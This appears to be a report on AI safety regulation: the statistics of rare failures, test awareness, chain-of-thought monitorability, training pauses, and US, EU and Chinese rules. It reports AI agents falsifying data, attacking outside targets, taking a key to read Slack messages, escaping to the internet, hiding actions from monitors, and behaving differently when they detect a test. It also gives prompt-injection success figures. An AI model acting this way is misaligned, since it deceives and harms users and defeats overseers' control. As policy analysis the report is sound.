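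Wasil and colleagues suggest gathering evidence about internal workings by giving developers perhaps 100 models that behave identically in a test, including some trained to disobey whenever supervision seems lax. A developer that claims to understand its models should be able to pick out the deceptive ones by looking inside them. In 2024 the researchers knew of no findings from this kind of work that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. OpenAI now lists monitors that read a model's internal activity among the methods it is investigating.

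The most ambitious evidence about training would be a mathematical proof that any model trained in a certain way must stay within stated limits. Researchers have proved narrow properties of some systems, for example that a small change to the input won't change the output, but there are few such guarantees for frontier models. More modest evidence would be a full record of training conditions. For example, OpenAI disclosed that its research model trained while agents could reach the internet without permission, which is evidence about how that model might behave, whatever its test scores.

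Company practices include security against theft, plans for emergencies, and safety culture (how staff and managers deal with warnings). The International Atomic Energy Agency sends experts to nuclear sites to watch people work, interview staff and review past decisions, and Wasil and colleagues propose similar assessments for AI companies. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff saw an alarm and advised that there was no need to stop the agents. No test of a model could have revealed that staff would respond this way.

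### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of trials and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5 percent, because any higher failure rate would make a clean record even less likely. This value is about 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 clean trials, the same as the number of patients in the earlier drug example.

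| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures in a billion requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 100 |

Few published tests of bad behaviour are close to this large. One of the largest appears in OpenAI's system card. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task, and Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. With only 100 runs, Apollo would have had about an 84 percent chance of seeing no falsification.

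In another 20,000 runs, the prompts explained what harm inaccurate data would cause, and Astra falsified nothing. By the formula above, its failure rate under those conditions is probably below 1 in 6,700. That upper bound is still 15 times too high to demonstrate a rate of 1 in 100,000.

Long tests are also expensive. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so 300,000 such runs would cost about $50 million, or five times CAISI's annual budget.

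Developers can reduce the number of trials they need by adding independent safeguards. Suppose a model misbehaves in at most 1 in 100,000 tasks, and a separate monitor misses at most 1 in 100 of the bad actions. If the two fail independently, both fail in at most 1 in 10 million tasks. The developer can support this figure with roughly 300,000 clean trials of the model and 300 of the monitor, instead of 30 million of the two together. But the same trick may work on both the model and the monitor, especially if they were trained on similar data, and the rate of joint failure would then be much higher than 1 in 10 million.

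### Why real use is harder than a test

Even 300,000 trials without a failure would show only how a system behaves under the conditions tested, and small changes in those conditions can greatly change the results. UK AISI put Astra in simulated hacking challenges in which someone appeared to have left internet access on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge, such as open-source software projects, in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 percent. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Other AI models simulated everything Astra could reach, so the attacks did no real damage. But many customers write vague instructions, and a developer that tested only the more explicit version would have reported a rate 30 times lower.

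Attackers make the problem worse because they search for the requests that work. In a prompt injection attack, for example, someone hides instructions in a web page or document to hijack an agent that reads it. Astra resisted 99.79 percent of these attacks in one of OpenAI's internal tests. An attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts at those odds would have an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A real attacker might do better by learning from each failure, or worse if someone noticed the early attempts.

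The security company Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 selected attacks and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5 percent of the time. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 27 percent. This is a large improvement in one generation, but 8.5 percent is still far from the rates in the table.

The number of requests matters too. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a billion requests would produce 10,000 failures, most of which might be trivial, such as a rude answer. But a regulator that wants to prevent catastrophes needs to limit the total risk across all requests. To keep the chance of a catastrophe below 1 in 100,000 over a billion requests, the chance per request would have to be below about 1 in 100 trillion. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take 300 trillion trials without a failure. For the worst risks, a developer therefore has to explain why the failure can't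 happen or why something else would contain it.

Evaluators are also running out of tests that are hard enough. METR estimates the length of the tasks each model can complete, much as UK AISI does for cyber tasks. In May 2026, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. This is a serious problem for inability arguments, because a test can't show the limits of a model that solves nearly everything in it.

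### Models that recognise tests

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution during the test. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but training could produce a similar pattern in an AI model without anyone intending it. If developers reward good behaviour mostly in situations that look like tests, a model may learn to behave well only in those situations.

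In September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI published a study in which they trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, not to take covert actions such as secretly breaking rules or withholding relevant information. In their tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

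Test awareness has remained common. At a high reasoning setting, Apollo found signs of it in the written reasoning of 41 percent of Astra's runs and 28 percent of GPT-5.5's. At Astra's maximum setting, the figure was 51 percent. Apollo, which had three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw did not provide "substantial evidence" about whether Astra was aligned.

These percentages are hard to interpret because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it and act no differently. Awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Astra sometimes noticed mistakes in UK AISI's simulation, and if it attacked only targets it had correctly identified as fake, the 60 attacks would be weaker evidence of how it would treat real targets. But UK AISI points out that other companies' models have wrongly described real systems as simulated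 before attacking them.

Building tests from real work is one way to reduce the problem. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past conversations and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue them. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs, about 1 in 1,600, and in 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In one flagged run, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without permission. Astra mentioned being tested in about 10 percent of its runs. It still did better than GPT-5.6 Sol when OpenAI considered only tasks in which neither model had mentioned being tested.

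This is probably the most persuasive alignment evidence in the system card, but it only compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra could be safer than Sol without being safe enough. OpenAI also cautions that its employees' tasks differ from its customers', so the rate may not hold for customers.

### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Models such as Astra write working notes, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. An expert quoted in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) said that reading these notes was one of the only ways investigators could reconstruct the Hugging Face break-in. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues ranked written reasoning among the three most promising foundations for a safety argument because a monitor could spot a dangerous plan before the model acted on it.

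OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. The system card attributes most of the decline in monitorability to shorter written reasoning, which often omits the evidence a monitor needs. Astra also depends less on written reasoning. UK AISI estimated that without it, Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, compared with less than four minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. In adversarial tests, Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors.

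OpenAI is still investigating the causes. Some experts told Fortune they were alarmed that Astra uses a looped transformer, a design that runs data through the same parts of the network several times, which allows more computation before the model writes anything. They worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

Monitors can also watch what a model does, and OpenAI expects them to catch most highly destructive actions even without the notes. Subtler sabotage is harder to catch. If a model does poorly on a safety test, for instance, its actions alone may not show whether it could have done better. OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour extends to unfamiliar situations. The system card doesn't give the limit, so outsiders can't tell how close Astra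 is to it.

### A ban, or a reason to wait?

If a law required OpenAI to prove that Astra's risk of contributing to a major cyberattack is below 1 in 100,000, no available test could provide that proof, and an honest regulator would have to refuse approval. Opponents can reasonably call this a ban and argue that legislators who want to ban the most capable models should say so and vote on it, instead of leaving the decision to a technical standard that nobody can meet. Refusing approval would also deprive defenders of a tool that finds flaws in their software, while open-weight models with similar abilities might arrive within months.

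Supporters of affirmative safety argue that developers should wait precisely because they can't yet show that their systems are safe. An aircraft maker that couldn't work out how to test a new wing would not get permission to carry passengers until it could. Wasil and colleagues cite NIST's voluntary risk framework, which recommends that companies stop building and using a system that poses catastrophic risks "until risks can be sufficiently managed".

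That recommendation helps them less than it seems to. It applies when a system presents an unacceptable risk, but it leaves open who has to show that the system does. Someone who puts the burden of proof on the regulator could accept NIST's advice and still release Astra.

The two sides agree about what a strict standard would do to Astra today, but neither side's conclusion applies to AI as a whole. Developers can still make inability arguments for weaker models, so the standard would stop only models with dangerous capabilities that nobody knows how to make safe enough. It is less clear how long it would stop them, though Clymer and colleagues thought that some trustworthiness arguments would probably need years of research into models' internal workings. A government that makes developers wait should therefore say what evidence would end the wait and pay for some of the research, or the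 critics will be right that it has imposed a ban.

### Standards that developers could meet

A regulator could also require narrower claims that testers can check, such as that a model lacks a particular dangerous capability. Companies already use this approach. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of the 12 companies with published safety policies set capability thresholds, and nine described conditions under which they would halt a release. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches its "High" level, and also during development for one that reaches "Critical".

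Under this policy, OpenAI treated Astra's biological capabilities as High but not Critical, because the model didn't cross the warning level on any of the company's four current tests of advanced biological design. OpenAI chose both the tests and the levels. A regulator could have outsiders choose them, insist on testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and require a margin for improvements after release. But fewer and fewer frontier models will meet this standard. Clymer and colleagues expect that any system able to automate half of all cognitive work would have some of the dangerous capabilities on their list.

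If a model does have a dangerous capability, a regulator could require the developer to show that its safeguards withstand outside attack. The regulator would give an independent team a fixed budget and full details of the safeguards, then refuse the release if the team got the model to help with, for example, the whole attack on the hospital. This would show roughly how much effort it takes to break the safeguards, though not how often they fail in billions of uses. The regulator could demand 100 hours of failed attacks for one model and 5,000 for a more dangerous one. A foreign intelligence service could outspend the testers, so the standard would protect better against criminals than against states.

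Loss of control requires a different test, because the danger can arise before the model has any customers. Inspectors could plant misbehaviour among a company's agents without warning its staff, then record whether the monitor raises an alarm and how long it takes someone to stop the agents. If the monitor caught all of 300 varied examples, it would probably miss fewer than 1 in 100 similar ones. The drill would also test the staff, which, judging by OpenAI's record before the break-in, seems at least as important as testing the software.

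None of these results would stay valid forever, because users find new ways around safeguards and developers change their models. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep checking after release and to revoke a certificate if new evidence undermines it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) likewise calls for attention to a system's capabilities and risks throughout its life. For an open-weight model, revoking a certificate would come too late, so the developer would need to show a much larger margin of safety before release.

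## Should the check come before training or before release?

A check before release would have come too late to prevent the main AI incidents of 2026, which happened inside the companies that built the models. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI had built only for internal use. In September, another OpenAI research model got onto the internet during training. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a less dramatic case. Employees had begun using a model trained for long tasks when it failed in ways that the company's tests had missed, and OpenAI suspended their access.

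### Which dangers arise before release?

Once a model's parameters are worth stealing, which may be well before training ends, a thief can take them and run the model without the developer's filters. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, gives the example of Meta's LLaMA model, which leaked in 2023.

Agents can also do damage during training and testing, when they have tools and nobody yet knows how they will behave. Even a safety test can be dangerous, as the Hugging Face attack showed. A law that required such tests before release, but set no rules for where developers ran them, could cause the kind of accident that legislators wanted to prevent.

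Automated AI research would also begin inside a company, since a developer whose models could build better ones would want to use them itself. OpenAI wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today" and that developers should not pursue it until they can do so safely, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. The company's own data support the first claim. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the company's agents rarely did high-level planning and needed human help for more than half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This danger seems less immediate than theft or a badly confined agent.

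Of the risks from advanced AI, misuse depends most on wide access. An employee might misuse a model, but a company knows who its employees are. A public release can give access to hundreds of millions of strangers, some of them criminals. Mass manipulation also depends on reaching a large audience. So a check before release would still be necessary even if every training run had passed a check before it began.

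### What could a regulator learn at each stage?

| Point of control | What a regulator can know | What a refusal could stop | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission above a computing threshold | Planned size, security, containment | The whole project | Research waits for officials to judge a forecast |
| Checks during training | Abilities and behaviour so far | Further training | Interrupted runs, constant monitoring |
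| Check before internal use | Test results for the model | Staff giving it access to real systems | Slower work, including safety research |
| Check before release | Test results and records of internal use | Misuse by customers, open-weight publication | Delayed benefits for customers and defenders |

Refusing permission before training is the only decision in the table that keeps a dangerous model from existing. By the time of release, the developer has paid for the training run and customers may be waiting, so a regulator would be under more pressure to approve the model.

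During training, evaluators can test unfinished versions of a model. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* summarises OpenAI's 2023 plan to test for dangerous capabilities at least every time the effective computing power used in training (adjusted for better algorithms) doubled. Going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations takes a little over three doublings, so evaluators would test the model about three times. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed a fourfold increase between tests. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* notes that one important skill, learning a task from examples in the user's request, had emerged fully over a fivefold increase. A dangerous ability might therefore appear between widely spaced tests.

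The risk rises again when employees start using a model, because they can give it access to the wider internet and the company's Slack messages and code. OpenAI now requires an alignment evaluation before wider internal use of Astra, but its experience with the model for long tasks shows why passing one evaluation isn't enough. OpenAI built new tests from the failures its staff had run into, began monitoring whole sessions and restored only limited access. Gradual internal use can therefore serve as a test if someone monitors it.

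### Why legislators count computing power

Before training begins, a developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use, and an official can check the figure. Training a frontier model is hard to hide because it takes large numbers of specialised chips from a small group of suppliers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) explains that models trained with more computing power also tend to be more capable.

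Training a standard language model takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the RAISE Act's threshold. The estimate depends only on these two numbers, so it would be the same whether the training data were poetry or virology.

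A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in a little over three years by one that takes 10²⁵, and the law would not cover the new model. Some researchers therefore want officials to revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. They also disagree about whether to count the computing power developers use after the main training run to refine a model or let it reason for longer.

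The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for the riskiest general-purpose models at 10²⁵ operations. Scholefield and colleagues found that proposals for international agreements would start regulating at levels from 10²¹ to 10²⁵, a 10,000-fold range, which suggests that nobody knows at what level models become dangerous. A threshold helps a regulator decide which developers to examine, but the regulator still has to examine them. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and nobody could have told from its size that agents were passing notes during its training.

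On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a measure tied more closely to what models can do. They want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building models that exceed agreed capability thresholds, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

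The proposal would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Developers can forecast perplexity fairly well from smaller training runs, so a regulator could use it before training. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published perplexity figures, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

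### Proposals for earlier checks

Miotti's *Taking control*, first published with Akash Wasil in 2023, proposes two computing thresholds to "gate" dangerous experiments. Developers could work freely below the lower threshold. Between the two, they would have to convince a regulator that the risk was acceptable before building the system. Above the higher threshold, initially 10²⁴ operations, only an international research consortium could proceed. This limit is a hundredth of the RAISE Act's threshold, so no company could build a model like today's best.

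Miotti suggests, for example, that a developer might have to show that its system can't deceive people autonomously, or that getting around its safeguards would cost an attacker more than $100,000. Nobody can measure either before the model is trained. A developer could offer results from a smaller model, but the regulator would have to judge whether they would hold for the larger one. Miotti concedes that experts don't know how to show affirmative safety.

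CFG also wants rules that apply before development, because it considers checks before deployment necessary but not sufficient. Models can reveal new abilities after release, recognise when they are being tested, or be stolen. CFG therefore says governments should decide which systems are too risky to build, perhaps including agents that plan over long periods, and require safety guarantees before development. The argument about theft is sound. But if evaluators can miss an ability in a finished model, a regulator who has only a plan to examine will know even less. Hidden abilities are therefore a better reason to ban a type of system than to judge each project in advance.

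Buhl and colleagues suggested in 2024 that safety cases could inform decisions about development as well as release. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". A model first learns to predict text in pretraining, then attempts tasks and learns from rewards in reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings problems that are hard to foresee.

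Under OpenAI's training safety guidelines, a team documents how it reduces misbehaviour, contains its agents and monitors them. Another employee then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent, which the team must answer. Any of the senior reviewers, who include a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, can stop the training run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alarm in time. OpenAI wants auditors to have enough access to check the argument and plans to publish what it learns from serious incidents, according to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*.

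The training team therefore bears the burden of proof, as affirmative safety requires, but the reviewers with a veto all work for OpenAI. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, notes that the guidelines also don't cover internal use or release. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the board and technical staff should have vetoes too. He would also count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. This is sensible because a failed attempt gives a warning and does little harm.

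### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI had already stopped some training before it wrote the guidelines. On July 20, when it discovered that agents had compromised its research systems, it shut down the service that ran software for training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It did so because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Smaller experiments continued, but in mid-August OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold.

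Before work resumed, OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly and monitored more of what its models did. Staff are now expected to pause an activity if the monitor raises a top-priority alarm about it and they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the monitored models' computing needs, which is expensive, but a large developer can afford it.

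These measures didn't prevent the next escape. On September 20, a research model in training exploited a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI halted training and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found unknown software flaws, routes to the internet and ways to communicate with one another. The company made repairs and resumed training on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

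On October 22, METR and Redwood Research announced that a pilot review earlier in the year had found further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

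Both pauses show that a company can stop training and start again within weeks. But OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume, and its improved defences failed within about a month of the first pause. An outside inspector might have missed the same gap, but would have had less reason to hurry.

In November, OpenAI divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review between stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that frontier training should now run without live internet access. OpenAI can also cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That cutoff would have been less useful in July, when the main problem was that nobody had noticed the attack.

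Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks came before pretraining began, and the company says it decided this independently of any security incident. The delay is therefore the closest of these cases to a check before training, although Anthropic set its own terms.

### The case against earlier checks

Before training, nobody can reliably predict everything a model will be able to do. Scholefield and colleagues note that, even for finished models, UK AISI has said its evaluations can't certify a system as safe. A regulator with only a forecast would probably block some harmless projects and approve some dangerous ones. Scholefield and colleagues also discuss Righetti's proposal for tests that would clearly persuade policymakers to intervene, such as a trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Even a harmless version of that trial requires a trained model.

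Requiring permission before training would also give officials power over experiments that nobody has tried. Safety researchers would need permission too, because they sometimes deliberately train misbehaving models to learn how to detect and correct them. When OpenAI moved its research to more secure systems, it gave safety work priority, but a significant number of jobs were still waiting in mid-August. A public agency with fewer experts could easily take longer. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would exempt most university researchers, who can't afford that much computing power, but one of 10²¹ would cover many more of them.

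Prediction is a much less serious problem if the regulator asks how AI agents will be contained instead of what they will be able to do. Before a run starts, inspectors can check whether agents could reach the internet, whether they share services they could exploit, and whether someone has the authority and the means to stop them. OpenAI's incidents involved these kinds of failures. A government could approve a company's facilities on this basis, much as governments do for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and let the company's researchers work there without asking permission for each experiment.

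Approval would have to lapse once models became much more capable, because a system that contained one generation of agents might not contain the next. OpenAI's agents found flaws in the company's defences that its staff had missed, so inspectors would need to test a facility with the strongest agents available.

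## What must developers show before release under current and proposed laws?

As of early December 2026, neither US nor EU law requires developers to have an official accept their safety evidence before they release a frontier model. China requires something close to permission, but its regulators mainly check whether a chatbot's answers are legally and politically acceptable. Several bills in Congress would let the federal government stop a release, though most would require the government to justify doing so.

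### The rules already adopted

The table compares the main laws with two American measures that developers follow only if they choose to.

| Rule | Who is covered | What must be shown, and to whom | Standard | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations | Tests, risk assessments and security measures, to the European Commission | Developer must assess and reduce systemic risks | The Commission, if it finds a serious risk |
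| California, New York and Illinois laws | Frontier models, with most duties on the largest developers | Safety frameworks and reports on new models, to the public; in Illinois, also a yearly independent audit | Mostly the developer's own framework | No official, on safety grounds alone |
| China's generative AI rules | Services for the public that could sway opinion | A security assessment and a filing, to the internet regulator | Mostly whether the content is acceptable | The internet regulator |
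| US order of June 2026 | Models that federal officials decide to cover | Access for up to 30 days, to federal agencies | None published | Nobody under the order |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Six companies | Internal controls, to an outside auditor and a board committee | None in law | Nobody |

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the computing threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only in August 2026. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

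A developer that has signed the EU's code of practice sends the Commission a report before it puts a model on the market, explaining why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. The report resembles a safety case, but the developer doesn't have to wait for an answer before release, and it is up to the Commission to find fault with the evidence. The Commission can then demand documents, test the model itself, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger.

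### How California and New York dropped their bans on risky releases

American states came closer to requiring affirmative safety in 2024 and 2025 than they do now. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Before training began, developers would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down.

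SB 1047 would have let developers judge the risk of their own models instead of requiring government approval before release. A developer would at least have needed a defensible reason to think its model safe enough to release, and California's attorney general could have sued if it judged badly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and that smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

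A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and to follow it. All developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, but the law does not ban risky releases.

New York's RAISE Act changed in much the same way. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the prohibition, cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and brought most of the text into line with SB 53. New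 York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents, which is shorter than California's 15 days.

The legislatures in both states approved limits on what developers may release, but the limits were dropped because the governors objected. Technology companies had lobbied hard against both bills. These outcomes are some evidence of what can become law, but little evidence of whether the original duties would have worked, because no court or regulator ever applied them.

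The disclosure laws also make a company's published promises legally binding. If a developer's framework rules out releasing a model without certain safeguards, a release without them breaks the law. But the developer writes the framework and can change it if it publishes its reasons. A company could therefore drop a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did in its safety policy in February 2026, and still comply.

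Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models, according to ML Strategies. Under California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, private bodies designated by the state would certify AI models. A certificate would help the developer defend itself against some lawsuits over injury or damage. This would reward developers for showing that a model is safe, but they could still release one without a certificate.

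### What the law counts as catastrophic

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm has to come about in one of three ways:

- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
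- it carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The phrase "single incident" excludes large losses that add up across separate incidents. If criminals used a model to commit 10,000 frauds worth $200,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single fraud would come close to the limit. The definition also excludes mass manipulation, concentration of power and economic shock unless they lead to one of the listed events.

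The definition says nothing about probability, so "foreseeable and material" could describe a chance of one in ten or one in 10,000.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill for federal oversight of frontier models, borrows most of the wording of California's definition. The main change is that the bill also covers helping someone develop or release a cyber weapon. California's definition covers cyberattacks mainly when the model acts without meaningful oversight, but people often direct AI-assisted attacks, as in the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025.

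Both definitions also include a version of the marginal risk test. They exclude information that is already public in a similar form, but only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model", so a developer can't excuse dangerous information by pointing out that a rival's chatbot already provides it. This prevents the problem described earlier, in which each new model adds little risk beyond the last while the total keeps growing. The bill is less clear about practical help with weapons, which counts only if it is "not publicly available". A developer might argue that an open-weight model already makes such help public.

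### China's test before launch

A company must carry out a security assessment and file the results with China's internet regulator before it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The regulator calls this a filing, but officials test the service and can withhold registration, so in practice it works much like a licence.

A national standard that took effect in November 2025 describes the test. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, which include threats to "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights. In a sample of at least 1,000 questions, at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions that it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of a sample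 of harmless questions, so a chatbot that refuses everything would fail.

These rules show that a government can check hundreds of AI services before launch without halting the industry, but they are a poor precedent for proving that a model won't cause a catastrophe. A model can pass with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, which may be tolerable for rude or politically awkward replies but not for working instructions for making a nerve agent. The test also doesn't measure whether an AI agent could break into a hardened network or escape its developer's control, although the Chinese framework described earlier acknowledges both dangers. The rules apply only to services for the public, so a company can use a model internally without filing.

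### Voluntary tests and an unwritten veto in Washington

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, told agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days. MeriTalk explains that this access would come before the developer shared the model with other trusted partners. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, welcomed the cooperation that had followed Anthropic's announcement of Mythos but doubted that every developer would behave as well. He said in his *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) that a purely voluntary system would let AI "remain the Wild West".

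Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the administration finished the framework by its August deadline. The tests measure whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, so they are narrower than the 2023 and 2024 summit declarations, and even than Trump's own AI Action Plan, which also asked for evaluations of biological and chemical risks.

On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding". However, no court can enforce it.

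The government has also shown that it can stop a model without any of these arrangements. The Commerce Department's export control directive of June 12, described earlier, was what Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, calls an "is-informed letter", a notice that a particular company needs a licence to export a particular product. It covered Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic said it restored access on July 1, the day after the government lifted the restrictions, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

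For almost three weeks, starting ten days after the president disclaimed any licensing requirement, an American developer needed the government's permission to offer its models. Export law is meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals and sets no standard for model safety. Several bills now before Congress would replace such improvised controls with written rules.

### What the bills would add

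| Proposal | Who is covered | What must be shown, and to whom | Standard | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for larger developers | Reports to the public; for the largest developers, regular outside assessments | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | The Commerce Secretary, for "imminent catastrophic risk" |
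| American AI Security Act | Models defined by Commerce Department rules | The model, its test results and release plans, to the National Security Agency (NSA) | The NSA's recommendations | The NSA, within a deadline |
| Senate negotiators' draft | The most advanced models | Not settled | A duty to design against catastrophic risks | The government, subject to challenge in court |
| Anthropic's draft | Large models from developers with high AI revenue or research spending | Safety plans and reports, to the public and outside evaluators | No near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or 50 casualties | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
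| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems with high training costs and revenue | The ability to shut the system down, to Homeland Security | Set by later rules | Homeland Security, after an incident |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, and advanced AI development for a time | No evidence would be enough for superintelligence | Prohibition | The law itself |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, described earlier, would come closest to requiring approval before release among the proposals that don't ban a whole class of systems. Most of the others would let a developer release its model unless someone in government objected.

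### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) gives June instead, perhaps because the same two members released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that month.

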